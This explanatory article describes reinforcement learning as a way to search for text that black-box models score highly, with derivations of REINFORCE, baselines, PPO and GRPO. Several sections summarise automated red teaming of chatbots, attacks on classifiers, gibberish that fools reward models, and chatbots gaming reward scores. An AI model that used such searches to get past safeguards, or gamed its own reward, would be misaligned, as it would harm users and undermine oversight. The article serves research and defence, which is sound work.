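# Reinforcement learning as a way to search for text that a black-box model scores highly

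## The problem: searching for text with only a score to go by

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a number that measures how well the attempt went, and becomes more likely to repeat attempts that earned high numbers. Among many other things, researchers use it to train text generators to write text that another model scores highly or responds to in a particular way. The other model can be a black box, meaning that its owner doesn't have to reveal its parameters (the numbers set during training), as long as it accepts text and returns something a program can turn into a score.

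People use the method to write better prompts and to test classifiers and scoring models. They mainly use it to find inputs that make language models misbehave, so that developers can fix the faults before someone exploits them.

### Tokens, and the number of possible texts

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and other symbols. Its *vocabulary* is the list of tokens it can use. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. BERT, a slightly older Google model still used in research on attacks, has 30,522.

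A text-generating model such as GPT-2 takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, runs the model again on the longer text and draws again. The probability of a whole text $z$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

$$p(z) = p(z_1)\, p(z_2 \mid z_1) \cdots p(z_T \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{T-1})$$

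Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPROMPT*, gave the search problem a compact general form. Write $V$ for the vocabulary and $R(z)$ for the score that comes back when someone submits the text $z$. For texts of a fixed length $T$, the task is

$$\max_{z \in V^T} R(z)$$

where $V^T$ is the set of all sequences of $T$ tokens. The symbol $R$ hides a good deal. It covers everything that happens between submitting the text and reading off the number, including a full run of the *target model*, the model whose score or behaviour the search tries to influence.

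Trying every $z$ and keeping the best would solve the problem exactly, but there are usually too many sequences to try. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are $50{,}257^5$, or about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$, sequences of just five tokens. Trying them all at a million queries a second would take roughly ten billion years. There are 2.5 billion sequences of two tokens, which one could conceivably try on one's own machine with a small target model, but not through a paid interface. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, put typical vocabularies at 10,000 words or more and typical sentences at 10 to 30 words, which makes at least $10^{40}$ possible sentences of 10 words and $10^{120}$ of 30 words.

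Editing an existing text instead of writing a new one shrinks the search space, but it is still large. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced only three tokens per text during training, using BERT's vocabulary. For any three given positions, there are about 28 trillion possible combinations.

### Why ordinary gradient ascent does not work

Neural networks normally learn by following a gradient. A program works out, for each adjustable number in the network, whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the score. It then adjusts each one slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats. Trying to improve a text this way presents two obstacles.

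One difficulty is that text is made of whole tokens. No series of tokens leads gradually from "cat" to "dog", so a search can't raise the score by changing a word in tiny steps. This is true even when all of the model's parameters are public. Such a model converts each token into a list of continuous numbers, called an embedding, and one can compute a gradient with respect to those numbers, but following it generally leads to a point that matches no token. Some methods use the result anyway, as a "soft prompt", which people cannot read or reuse with a different model. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, instead uses the gradient to suggest which tokens to swap. Deng and colleagues tested it on seven text-classification tasks with 16 labelled examples per class. Its prompts averaged 56.7% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for prompts written by people.

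The other obstacle is that the target's parameters are often secret. A program needs them to compute the gradient of the score, because it has to work backwards through every layer of the target. A company that sells access to a model through an online interface usually gives out the model's responses and little else. *Black-box access* means being able to send inputs and see outputs, but not parameters or gradients.

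Black boxes differ in how much they give away, and the difference matters a lot for search. Chen and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their attacker could see the probability that the classifier gave to each label. On SNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, the classifier still labelled only 2.03% of the altered pairs correctly, and the attack needed 13 queries per pair on average. Rival methods that saw nothing but the winning label got the figure down to 1.30%, but with a budget of 1,000 queries. A probability that shifts a little with each edit shows whether the search is getting warmer. A bare label shows nothing until it flips. (The 13 queries cover the attack alone and leave out those spent on training the attacker beforehand.)

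Reinforcement learning avoids both obstacles by adjusting the parameters of a text generator, called the *policy*, rather than the text itself. These parameters are continuous, and the searcher can compute their gradients because the policy is the searcher's own model. The searcher uses the target's score only as a number attached to each finished text, so nobody has to differentiate it. Ranzato and colleagues stressed this point when they chose the method for training text generators.

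### Where the score comes from

Sometimes the target itself supplies the score. A classifier returns probabilities, and a reward model (a model that rates answers, on which more below) returns a single number. For the classifier, Chen and colleagues used the drop in confidence as the *reward*, the number that the policy learns to increase:

$$R = C(y_{\text{true}} \mid x) - C(y_{\text{true}} \mid x')$$

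Here $x$ is the original text, $x'$ is the altered text, and $C(y_{\text{true}} \mid \cdot)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. In one of the paper's examples, changing the full stop at the end of a sentence to the letter "g" moved BERT from 92% confidence in the correct label to 58% confidence in a wrong one. The probability of the correct label was then at most 42%, so the reward was at least 0.5.

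A chatbot or an image generator returns a response without a score, so something else, called the *judge*, has to score it. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) deliberately defined the judge loosely, so that it could be a neural network that detects offensive language or a short Python function that checks a reply for a social security number. This setup makes the reward less reliable. Targets often pick their responses partly at random, so the same text can earn different rewards on different tries. The judge also makes mistakes, which go straight into the reward.

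Researchers can sometimes choose between these set-ups. Chen and colleagues also wanted to attack chatbots, but querying a chatbot throughout training is expensive, so they trained against Llama Guard 4, a cheaper classifier that flags unsafe prompts, and submitted the results to the chatbots only afterwards. This training made the attacks somewhat more effective in every setting. With Llama Guard as judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses were safe in 11.5% of cases, against 15.5% for the same attacker without reinforcement learning. On the newer GPT-5.4-mini the figures were 92.6% and 97.7%, and under a different judge 84.0% and 84.4%. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, however, most of the attack's effect came from the step-by-step word substitution wrapped around the attacker, which works without any training.

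### One pass round the loop

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, describe a system at NVIDIA that shows the basic loop clearly. Their policy was Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model with about eight billion parameters. One pass goes like this:

1. The policy receives a description of a goal, some behaviour that the target ought not to show, and writes a batch of texts meant to bring it about.
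2. A program sends each text to the target and collects the response.
3. A judge, here another language model with a written marking scheme, decides whether the response shows the behaviour. A text that succeeds earns a high reward. A well-formed text that fails earns a low one, and output too garbled to contain an attack earns a little less than that.
4. The training algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that the texts with higher rewards become more probable and those with lower rewards less so.

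Then the changed policy writes a new batch, and the loop starts again. Each complete text that the policy writes and the judge scores is a *rollout*.

The policy gets no examples of better texts during this loop and learns only from differences between rewards. Suppose it writes four texts and only the third succeeds. The update makes that text and similar ones more likely, so the next batch will probably contain more of them. If all four fail in the same way, their rewards are equal and the policy has nothing to learn from. If texts like the third keep succeeding, the policy may eventually write nothing else. Rare rewards and a search that settles on one answer are the two main difficulties of this approach.

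### Who searches this way, and why

The most ordinary use is writing prompts for everyday tasks. A language model's accuracy depends on the wording of its instructions, and people find good wordings mostly by trial and error. *RLPE* (2026) instead trains an "advisor" model to write the prompt. The advisor receives a batch of questions with a second model's answers and their scores, and learns to write a prompt that corrects the errors. It needs only query access to the second model.

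Image generators are even more sensitive to wording. In *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-2 to rewrite users' requests for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The reward combined how well the image matched the original request with a prediction of how attractive people would find it, averaged over three images per prompt to reduce random variation. On requests from real users, the attractiveness score rose from 5.47 to 6.26, compared with 5.87 for prompts that people had polished by hand. Most of this gain came before reinforcement learning, when training the model to imitate human-written prompts raised the score to 6.15.

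Later systems changed the judge more than they changed the loop. Tencent Hunyuan's *PromptEnhancer* (2025) uses a judge that checks 24 points, such as whether the image leaves out what the request excludes or contains the right number of objects. In *PRISM* (2026) a single model both rewrites the prompt and assesses the image.

Other users want to find failures. Some look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Others audit reward models, where the stakes are higher. A reward model learns from human preferences to rate answers, and developers then train chatbots to get high ratings. If the reward model rates some bad answers highly, the chatbot can learn to give them.

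In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) audited a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark, using only the scores it returned. GPT-5's answers to 100 test prompts averaged +17.48. Two versions of their trained search produced obvious gibberish that averaged +33.64 and +43.78. The reward model does not score all nonsense highly, since random strings of tokens averaged −3.42 and none beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. High-scoring gibberish is therefore rare, and random sampling did not find it.

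This kind of audit can also help fix the model. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to find poor answers that a reward model overrated. They added about 1,000 of these to the reward model's training data as examples of worse answers, then retrained the model. After two rounds, their own attack stopped working. Chatbots could train against the repaired reward models for three times as many steps before they began to game the score.

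*Red teaming* means attacking a system on behalf of its owner or users to find and fix its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes manual, automated and mixed versions. The argument for automation is mostly about scale, because human testers cost money and can think of only so many attacks. Perez and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after users provoked it into racist and sexual posts. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed that one.

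Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, while a classifier flagged offensive replies. Half a million questions from an untrained generator drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, though most of those questions were variations on one theme. In an earlier dataset, 36% of the questions written by paid human adversaries were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from the trained generators. This suggests that people and models probe different weaknesses, so human testers are still useful.

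By 2026 another motive was to produce enough attacks for training. OpenAI's announcement of an automated red-teaming model, *GPT-Red* (2026), argues that human exercises yield useful attacks but far too few to train a more robust model.

### From REINFORCE to frontier-scale training

The mathematics is much older than the language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced REINFORCE, a family of rules that adjust a network's parameters along the gradient of its expected reward. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues applied it to networks for translation, summarisation and image captioning. Their rewards came from formulas that count word sequences shared with a reference text, so they involved no black-box model. In 2022, several groups used rewards that depended on models instead. Perez and colleagues used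 a chatbot and a classifier, Deng and colleagues used a language model performing a task, and Hao and colleagues used an image generator and models that scored its images.

Since then, the loop has changed less than the amount of computing behind it. In 2024, OpenAI added a reward for attacks that differed from earlier ones. In 2026, *GPT-Red*, by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, reported training a red-teaming model with as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. GPT-Red could still query its targets only a limited number of times, but it often saw more than their replies, including the probabilities they had given to their own tokens. The targets were also no longer fixed, because the defending models were learning at the same time.

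## How scores replace gradients

The loop ends with an update that makes high-scoring texts more probable. To derive this update, we first treat writing as a series of decisions.

### Writing as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system is in some state and picks an action. The action leads to a new state, possibly with an element of chance, and may earn a reward. ("Markov" means that the current state holds everything that bears on what happens next.) Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, fitted text generation to this scheme, and Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, still use essentially the same version ten years later:

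- The state is the text so far, including any input the policy started from, such as the description of a goal.
- The action is the next token.
- The transition appends that token to the text. It involves no chance.
- The reward is zero until the text ends, either because the policy picks an end-of-text token or because it reaches a length limit. Then the whole text earns $R(z)$.

Yu and colleagues compare this with the game of Go, where the reward comes only at the end of the game.

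Text is easier to handle than most reinforcement-learning problems because its transitions are certain. A policy that picks the token "cat" always gets a text ending in "cat", whereas a robot that pushes a cup may not get the same result each time. Until the text ends, the only randomness is in the policy's choices, and the searcher knows their probabilities exactly. This is no longer true when the policy works over several turns, as in a conversation with a chatbot. The state then includes responses from outside, which are partly random, as Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers. The algebra below still works in this case, because the policy's parameters don't affect how the chatbot answers a given message.

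Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, $x$ for its input and $\pi_\theta(z)$ for the probability that it writes the text $z$. As before, this is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(z) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

### The policy gradient, line by line

The original task was to find one text with the highest possible $R(z)$. Reinforcement learning swaps it for a related task, which is to find parameters that maximise the policy's average reward:

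$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(z)] = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z)\, R(z)$$

The sum runs over all possible texts. The reward jumps about from one text to the next, but the average changes smoothly with $\theta$, because the probabilities do. The swap doesn't lose the original answer either. A policy that always writes the highest-scoring text has the highest possible average. (It also has no variety at all, which is one reason why these searches tend to settle on a single answer.)

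The gradient of the average reward follows in four lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J(\theta) &= \nabla_\theta \sum_z \pi_\theta(z)\, R(z) \\
&= \sum_z R(z)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(z) \\
&= \sum_z \pi_\theta(z)\, R(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z) \\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[R(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition. The second moves the gradient inside the sum, where it acts only on $\pi_\theta(z)$, which removes the target's derivative. $R(z)$ is a constant here because changing $\theta$ changes how often the policy writes a given text, but not what the target does with it.

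The second line is correct but useless in practice, since nobody can add up $10^{23}$ terms. The third line fixes this with a fact about logarithms, that $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, and so $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. Every term now carries the weight $\pi_\theta(z)$, which makes the sum an average over texts that the policy writes. One can estimate an average by sampling. With $N$ rollouts $z^{(1)}, \ldots, z^{(N)}$, the estimate is

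$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(z^{(i)})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z^{(i)})$$

The target supplies only the number $R$, and the searcher computes $\nabla \log \pi$ by ordinary backpropagation through the policy. Together these give the *policy gradient*, which Williams's REINFORCE rule follows to update the policy.

Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, trace the formula to several groups in the 1960s, before Williams, including one that worked on nuclear reactor design. They stress that it works for any function whose output one can observe, including simulators that have no derivative. Statisticians call $\nabla \log \pi$ the "score function", which is unrelated to the target's score. Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*, used the same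 derivation to tune prompts for GPT-3 without seeing its parameters.

Mohamed and colleagues also point out that the gradient equals the covariance between the reward and $\nabla \log \pi$. It therefore depends only on how rewards differ between texts. If every text earns the same reward, the gradient is zero, however high that reward is.

The formula also works when rewards are random. $R(z)$ is then the text's average reward, and one noisy reward per text still gives a gradient estimate that is correct on average, though with higher variance.

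Without the target's derivative, the gradient estimate is often noisier. When someone can differentiate the scoring function, they can instead use the pathwise gradient, which works backwards through the function. In Mohamed and colleagues' simple tests, the pathwise gradient often had less variance, though no method was best for every function. It can't be used with a black-box target because it needs the derivative.

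### Subtracting a baseline

Much of the noise comes from the overall level of the rewards, which carries no information about which text is better. The standard remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ from every reward and use $R(z) - b$ instead. This difference is the *advantage*. Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient exactly as it was, because the extra term averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z)\big] = b \sum_z \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(z) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_z \pi_\theta(z) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

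Probabilities sum to one, so no change of parameters can make every text more likely. If every text gets the same bonus, its effects on the policy's parameters cancel out on average. For the proof to work, $b$ must not depend on the text it applies to, because otherwise it couldn't be moved outside the sum.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and every text is one token long. The policy has three parameters, called *logits*, one for each token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of the three exponentials. All three logits start at zero, so each token has probability 1/3.

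With a softmax, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits is one minus the probability for the token that the policy picked, and the negative of its probability for every other token. If a, b and c are equally likely, picking a gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). If the policy then writes a, b, a, c and the scores are 0, 1, 0, 0, the baseline is the mean score, 0.25.

| Text | Reward | Advantage | Push on a | Push on b | Push on c |
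|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −0.25 | −0.167 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| b | 1 | 0.75 | −0.250 | 0.500 | −0.250 |
| a | 0 | −0.25 | −0.167 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| c | 0 | −0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 | −0.167 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.1875 | −0.0625 |

A step size of 4 changes the logits to −0.5, 0.75 and −0.25. The probability of b rises from 0.33 to about 0.60, while the probabilities of a and c fall to 0.17 and 0.22.

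The update is also noisy. If a and c always score zero, they are equally useless, but a fell further than c because it happened to come up twice. There was also a 20% chance, $(2/3)^4$, that the four samples would contain no b, in which case nothing would have changed.

Using the batch's own mean as the baseline introduces a small bias because each text influences its own baseline. This multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/N$, a reduction of a quarter with four samples, but doesn't change its direction. Diao and colleagues correct this by dividing by $N-1$ instead of $N$. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the bias negligible, which is true for large batches.

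If every score were 10 higher, the four texts would earn 10, 11, 10 and 10. The baseline would keep the update the same as before. Without it, the averaged gradient would be (1.58, −0.67, −0.92), so the probability of b, the best token, would fall, and a would become the most likely token only because it was sampled twice. These errors would cancel over enough batches, but a search with a limited number of queries can't run that many. Offsets this large are realistic, since the reward model that Zhang and colleagues audited scored GPT-5's answers well above 10 on average.

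### Which baseline is best

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a common answer, that the expected reward is the baseline with the lowest variance. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, repeat an older derivation that gives a different one. The part of the variance that depends on $b$ is $\mathbb{E}[\lVert\nabla \log \pi\rVert^2 (R - b)^2]$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

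$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z)\rVert^2\, R(z)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z)\rVert^2\big]}$$

This is also an average reward, but it gives more weight to texts with longer gradients. The two averages are equal only when gradient length is unrelated to reward.

The three-token example shows that the expected reward can be a much worse baseline than the best one. If b always scores 1 and the others 0, we can compute the variance of a single-sample estimate, summed over the three logits. At the start, all three gradients have the same length, so the expected reward and the best baseline are both 1/3, and subtracting 1/3 halves the variance from 0.148 to 0.074. After the update, the expected reward is 0.60 but the best baseline is only 0.26, because the rarer tokens a and c now produce much longer gradients than b does. The variance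 is then 0.020 with the best baseline, 0.056 with no baseline, and 0.087 with the expected reward. Subtracting the expected reward can therefore be worse than subtracting nothing, at least once the policy mostly succeeds.

It is less clear how much this matters for large models. Measuring the gradient's length for every text takes a lot of computation, so Hao, Dong and colleagues assume that it grows with the number of tokens and weight each reward by the length of the text. They compared this with GRPO, a popular method that subtracts the plain average and divides by the spread of the rewards. On three sets of mathematics problems, accuracy at the first attempt barely differed, at 95.3% against GRPO's 95.1%, 68.5% against 68.0%, and 50.0% against 50.2%. The largest gap was on the hardest set, where the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was 85.3% against 81.3%.

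### The first attempts on text

In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues applied REINFORCE to text generation to fix two faults in the usual training. First, generators normally learn by predicting the next word of a correct text, but in use they have to continue from their own words, so early mistakes lead to situations that training didn't cover. Second, the usual training rewards each correct word separately, whereas people judged whole outputs with word-matching formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE.

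Their gradient for each word is the one in the three-token example. They noticed that it is almost identical to the gradient for ordinary next-word prediction, except that the word the policy picked replaces the correct answer and the result is multiplied by the advantage. REINFORCE is thus a form of imitation in which the model learns to produce texts like its own better-than-average ones and becomes less likely to produce the rest.

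Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE alone to converge in a reasonable time from random parameters. A random generator chooses among roughly 10,000 words at each position, so it almost never writes anything worth reinforcing. After ordinary training, one of their models was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 words.

The MIXER method began with ordinary training and then introduced REINFORCE, starting at the end of the text. At first, the policy generated only the last two or three words and was trained with the reward only on those. Training then extended this stretch backwards, two or three words at a time, until it covered the whole text. Mixing the two kinds of training without this gradual extension didn't work.

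MIXER raised the ROUGE score for writing headlines to 16.22, from 13.01 for the same kind of network after ordinary training alone. BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73 for translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 for image captions.

The headline experiments also showed that rewarding a policy with one metric can lower its score on another, even when both are meant to measure roughly the same thing, in this case the quality of a summary. A model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 it would have had without reinforcement learning. A model trained on BLEU scored 9.32.

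### One score for many tokens

Real texts have more than one token, and this raises the problem of *credit assignment*, working out which choices led to the reward. Since the log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so is its gradient:

$$(R(z) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (R(z) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

The same advantage multiplies every term. If the text scored well, every token in it becomes more likely in its context, including tokens that didn't affect the score. The math is the same whether the whole text is treated as one action or as a series of actions, as long as all the tokens share one advantage.

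Suppose that texts in the three-token example are two tokens long, that only the first token affects the score, and that the policy picks the two tokens independently. It samples ac, bc, ab and ca, which score 0, 1, 0 and 0. The probabilities for the first token change exactly as before. But c happened to follow b in the text that scored 1, so a step size of 4 also raises the probability of c in second place from 0.33 to 0.51, even though the second token has no effect on the score.

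Such errors cancel in the long run. If a token has no influence on the final reward, the argument about baselines applies to it, so the expected push on its probability is zero. Sharing the score equally therefore adds noise to the gradient but no bias.

The noise in the gradient estimate grows with the length of the text. Li and colleagues describe the gradient for a whole text as a sum of random terms, all multiplied by one final score, with variance that builds up as in a random walk. In their experiments with the base version of Qwen3-8B, training with the usual baselines went well for hundreds of steps, then collapsed as the gradient surged.

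Giving every token an equal share of the score is, according to Zhang, a crude approximation that works for shorter texts. Zhang reports that a model takes around 500 tokens on easy mathematics problems, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averages about 23,000 on hard competition problems. Software agents can use more than 100,000, and dozens of correct actions may then share the penalty for one wrong action near the beginning. Prompts are often short. Hao and colleagues, for example, limited the rewritten prompts for their image generator to between 15 and 75 tokens, choosing the limit at random each time.

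Giving every token the same credit becomes less accurate when several rewards are combined, even in short texts. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), the comparison method added up the advantages from all the rewards and gave the total to every token. Most of the credit on a token then came from rewards unrelated to it, and that share grew with the number of rewards. Sending each reward mainly to the tokens that affected it gave better average results on all three tasks and all six models tested. In the database-query task, one model's answers also became 40% shorter, because reasoning that didn't affect the query got less credit.

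### Valuing unfinished texts

A more precise approach asks how each token changed the prospects of the text. Write $s_t$ for the text before token $t$, and $v(s_t)$ for its *value*, the average final reward when the policy carries on from there. Because the transition is certain, picking token $z_t$ leads to exactly one new state, $s_{t+1}$. The token's own advantage is therefore the change in value:

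$$A_t = v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$$

The value of a finished text is its reward. In the two-token example, the value is 1/3 before the text bc begins, 1 after b, and still 1 after c, so b gets an advantage of 2/3 and c gets zero. The advantages of a text's tokens always sum to $R(z) - v(s_1)$, the advantage of the whole text, so the method divides the same total credit among the tokens according to how much each one changes the value.

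Nobody knows $v$, so Yu and colleagues estimated it by sampling. At every position in a text, their program had the policy complete the rest several times and averaged the completions' scores. They used this in SeqGAN, which trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real texts from generated ones. The reward is the probability the discriminator assigns to a text being real. They could differentiate the discriminator, but they used only its output because text can't change in tiny steps.

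SeqGAN did better than ordinary training in the paper's tests. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged 60 poems and took 54% of SeqGAN's for human work, compared with 42% of those from a generator with ordinary training and 60% of those written by people. These results don't show how much the repeated completions contributed, because the other reinforcement-learning system in the study scored completions in the same way, but with BLEU as its reward.

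SeqGAN also needed enough ordinary training before reinforcement learning began. With too little, the discriminator gave nearly all of the generator's texts equally low rewards, and learning was slow and unstable.

Repeated completion needs no extra model and gives estimates that are right on average, but it takes many queries. For a text of 20 tokens, scoring 16 completions at each of the 19 unfinished positions, plus the text itself, takes 305 queries instead of one. This is manageable when the scorer is a small network on the same machine. When the target is a paid chatbot, it would usually be better to use those queries to score 305 different texts.

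The alternative is to train a second network, often called a critic, to predict the value. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an early system that tried to improve on Ranzato and colleagues' method by predicting the score that would follow each token. Ranzato and colleagues had used a small linear model to predict the reward at each word, but only as a baseline. Hao and colleagues, in their 2022 work on image prompts, trained a separate value model that started from the same parameters as the policy. A critic takes computing power and memory but needs no extra queries to the target, because it learns from rollouts that already have scores.

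It is safer to use the critic only as a baseline, so that each token's advantage is $R(z) - v(s_t)$. The critic's errors then add noise to the gradient but don't bias it. This doesn't fully solve the problem of credit, because even if only the second token of a text affected the score, the first would still get credit or blame for whichever second token was sampled. Using $v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$ as the advantage would correctly give the first token zero, but only if the critic were accurate, since its errors would now bias the gradient.

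Accurate critics are hard to train for language. Manvi and colleagues point out that a critic has to learn both what earns a reward and what the policy is likely to write next, and that every unfinished version of a text gets the same final score. They improved the critic's predictions by giving it other rollouts from the same input, along with their rewards. A black-box search often has these rollouts already, since the policy usually writes several texts per goal.

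The critic's input must not include the rollout it evaluates, because the critic would then output the known reward and every advantage would be zero. When Manvi and colleagues included the rollout, the critic's training error fell to zero, and its token values on new texts did not correlate with those of their working critic.

Current update rules differ in how finely they assign credit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) contrasts PPO, which gives each token its own advantage, with GRPO, which gives one advantage to the whole text.

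Li and colleagues' method falls between these. It has no critic, but calculates a separate baseline for each position from a group of rollouts, giving more weight to those whose gradients have been large up to that point. To limit computation, it estimates the size of the gradients from the policy's token probabilities alone. The baselines reduce noise but don't identify which tokens earned the reward. Even so, with four rollouts per problem the method matched the performance of groups of 32, and it cut the number of tokens generated in training by more than 65%. The rewards came from mathematics problems, whose answers take almost no compute to check. In a black-box search, each rollout also requires at least one query to the target, so using fewer rollouts would save more.

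## The update rules in use: PPO, GRPO and their relatives

The plain policy gradient uses each rollout for only one step, because its formula averages over texts from the current policy and each update changes that policy. This is wasteful when every rollout requires a query to a paid chatbot. The steps are also noisy, and nothing in the formula limits their size. In the three-token example, a single batch of four texts raised the probability of b from 33% to 60%. A step that is too large can do lasting damage, because the changed policy also generates the next batch. If most of those texts are bad, their rewards give little information about how to recover.

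Most current systems keep the policy gradient and add safeguards to it.

### PPO: reusing rollouts, within limits

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several steps on each batch. Their method, PPO, corrects for the change in the policy with a probability ratio:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z_t \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})}$$

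Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely to pick a token as the old one was, that token's advantage is multiplied by 1.5. Before the first gradient step, the ratio is 1 for every token, so the gradient of $\rho_t A_t$ equals the plain policy gradient.

The ratio alone doesn't make reuse safe. Take the batch a, b, a, c again, in which only b scored. The corrected average keeps rising until the policy writes b every time, so enough steps on this batch would turn one success into a certainty. PPO therefore clips the ratio:

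$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops increasing once the ratio rises above 1.2 for a token with a positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 for a token with a negative advantage. In the example, raising b above 40% doesn't increase the objective any further. If earlier steps have moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the full gradient pushes the probability back.

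Clipping works when the update is made in many small steps, but it is not a hard limit. It does nothing at a ratio of 1, so one step of size 4 would still take b to 60%.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Without clipping, the average score was −0.39, because training on one of the robots ended far below random. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ raised the average to 0.82. The best alternative, a penalty on the distance from the old policy, reached 0.74. These experiments used small networks to move joints, but the method also worked for text, and Hao and colleagues used it to train their model for writing image prompts.

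Some later systems compute the ratio for the whole text, which is the product of the token ratios. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes its formula this way. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) do the same in *PISmith*, where they trained a model to test defences against prompt injection, which is text planted in a model's input to make it obey someone other than its user. In theory, this makes the limit much tighter. If each token's ratio may reach 1.2, the probability of a 100-token text can grow about 80 million times before every token hits its limit. If the same limit applies to the ratio of the whole text, the text's probability can grow by only 20%, an average of about 0.18% per token.

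### GRPO: comparing rollouts with each other

PPO normally gets its advantages from a critic, which for language models is often another network as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, to avoid training one. The policy writes a group of $N$ texts for the same input, and their average reward is the baseline:

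$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_N)}$$

Every token of text $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$, which then goes into PPO's clipped formula. With $T_i$ for the length of text $i$, the whole objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

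The last term is the KL penalty, explained below.

Deng and colleagues had used the same normalisation for prompt search two years earlier. They subtracted the mean reward and divided by the standard deviation for each input separately, because almost any prompt gets a high reward on some inputs. When the task is to change a sentence's style, for example, a sentence that needs only a few new words is easy to get right.

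GRPO saves memory by dropping the critic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says this leaves two sets of model weights instead of three, but that people often run GRPO with far more samples per input. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. In a black-box search, GRPO therefore needs less memory on the searcher's hardware but often more queries. The extra queries matter most when there are many goals, because each goal needs its own group of samples. A search for one prompt with one goal can compare all its rollouts anyway.

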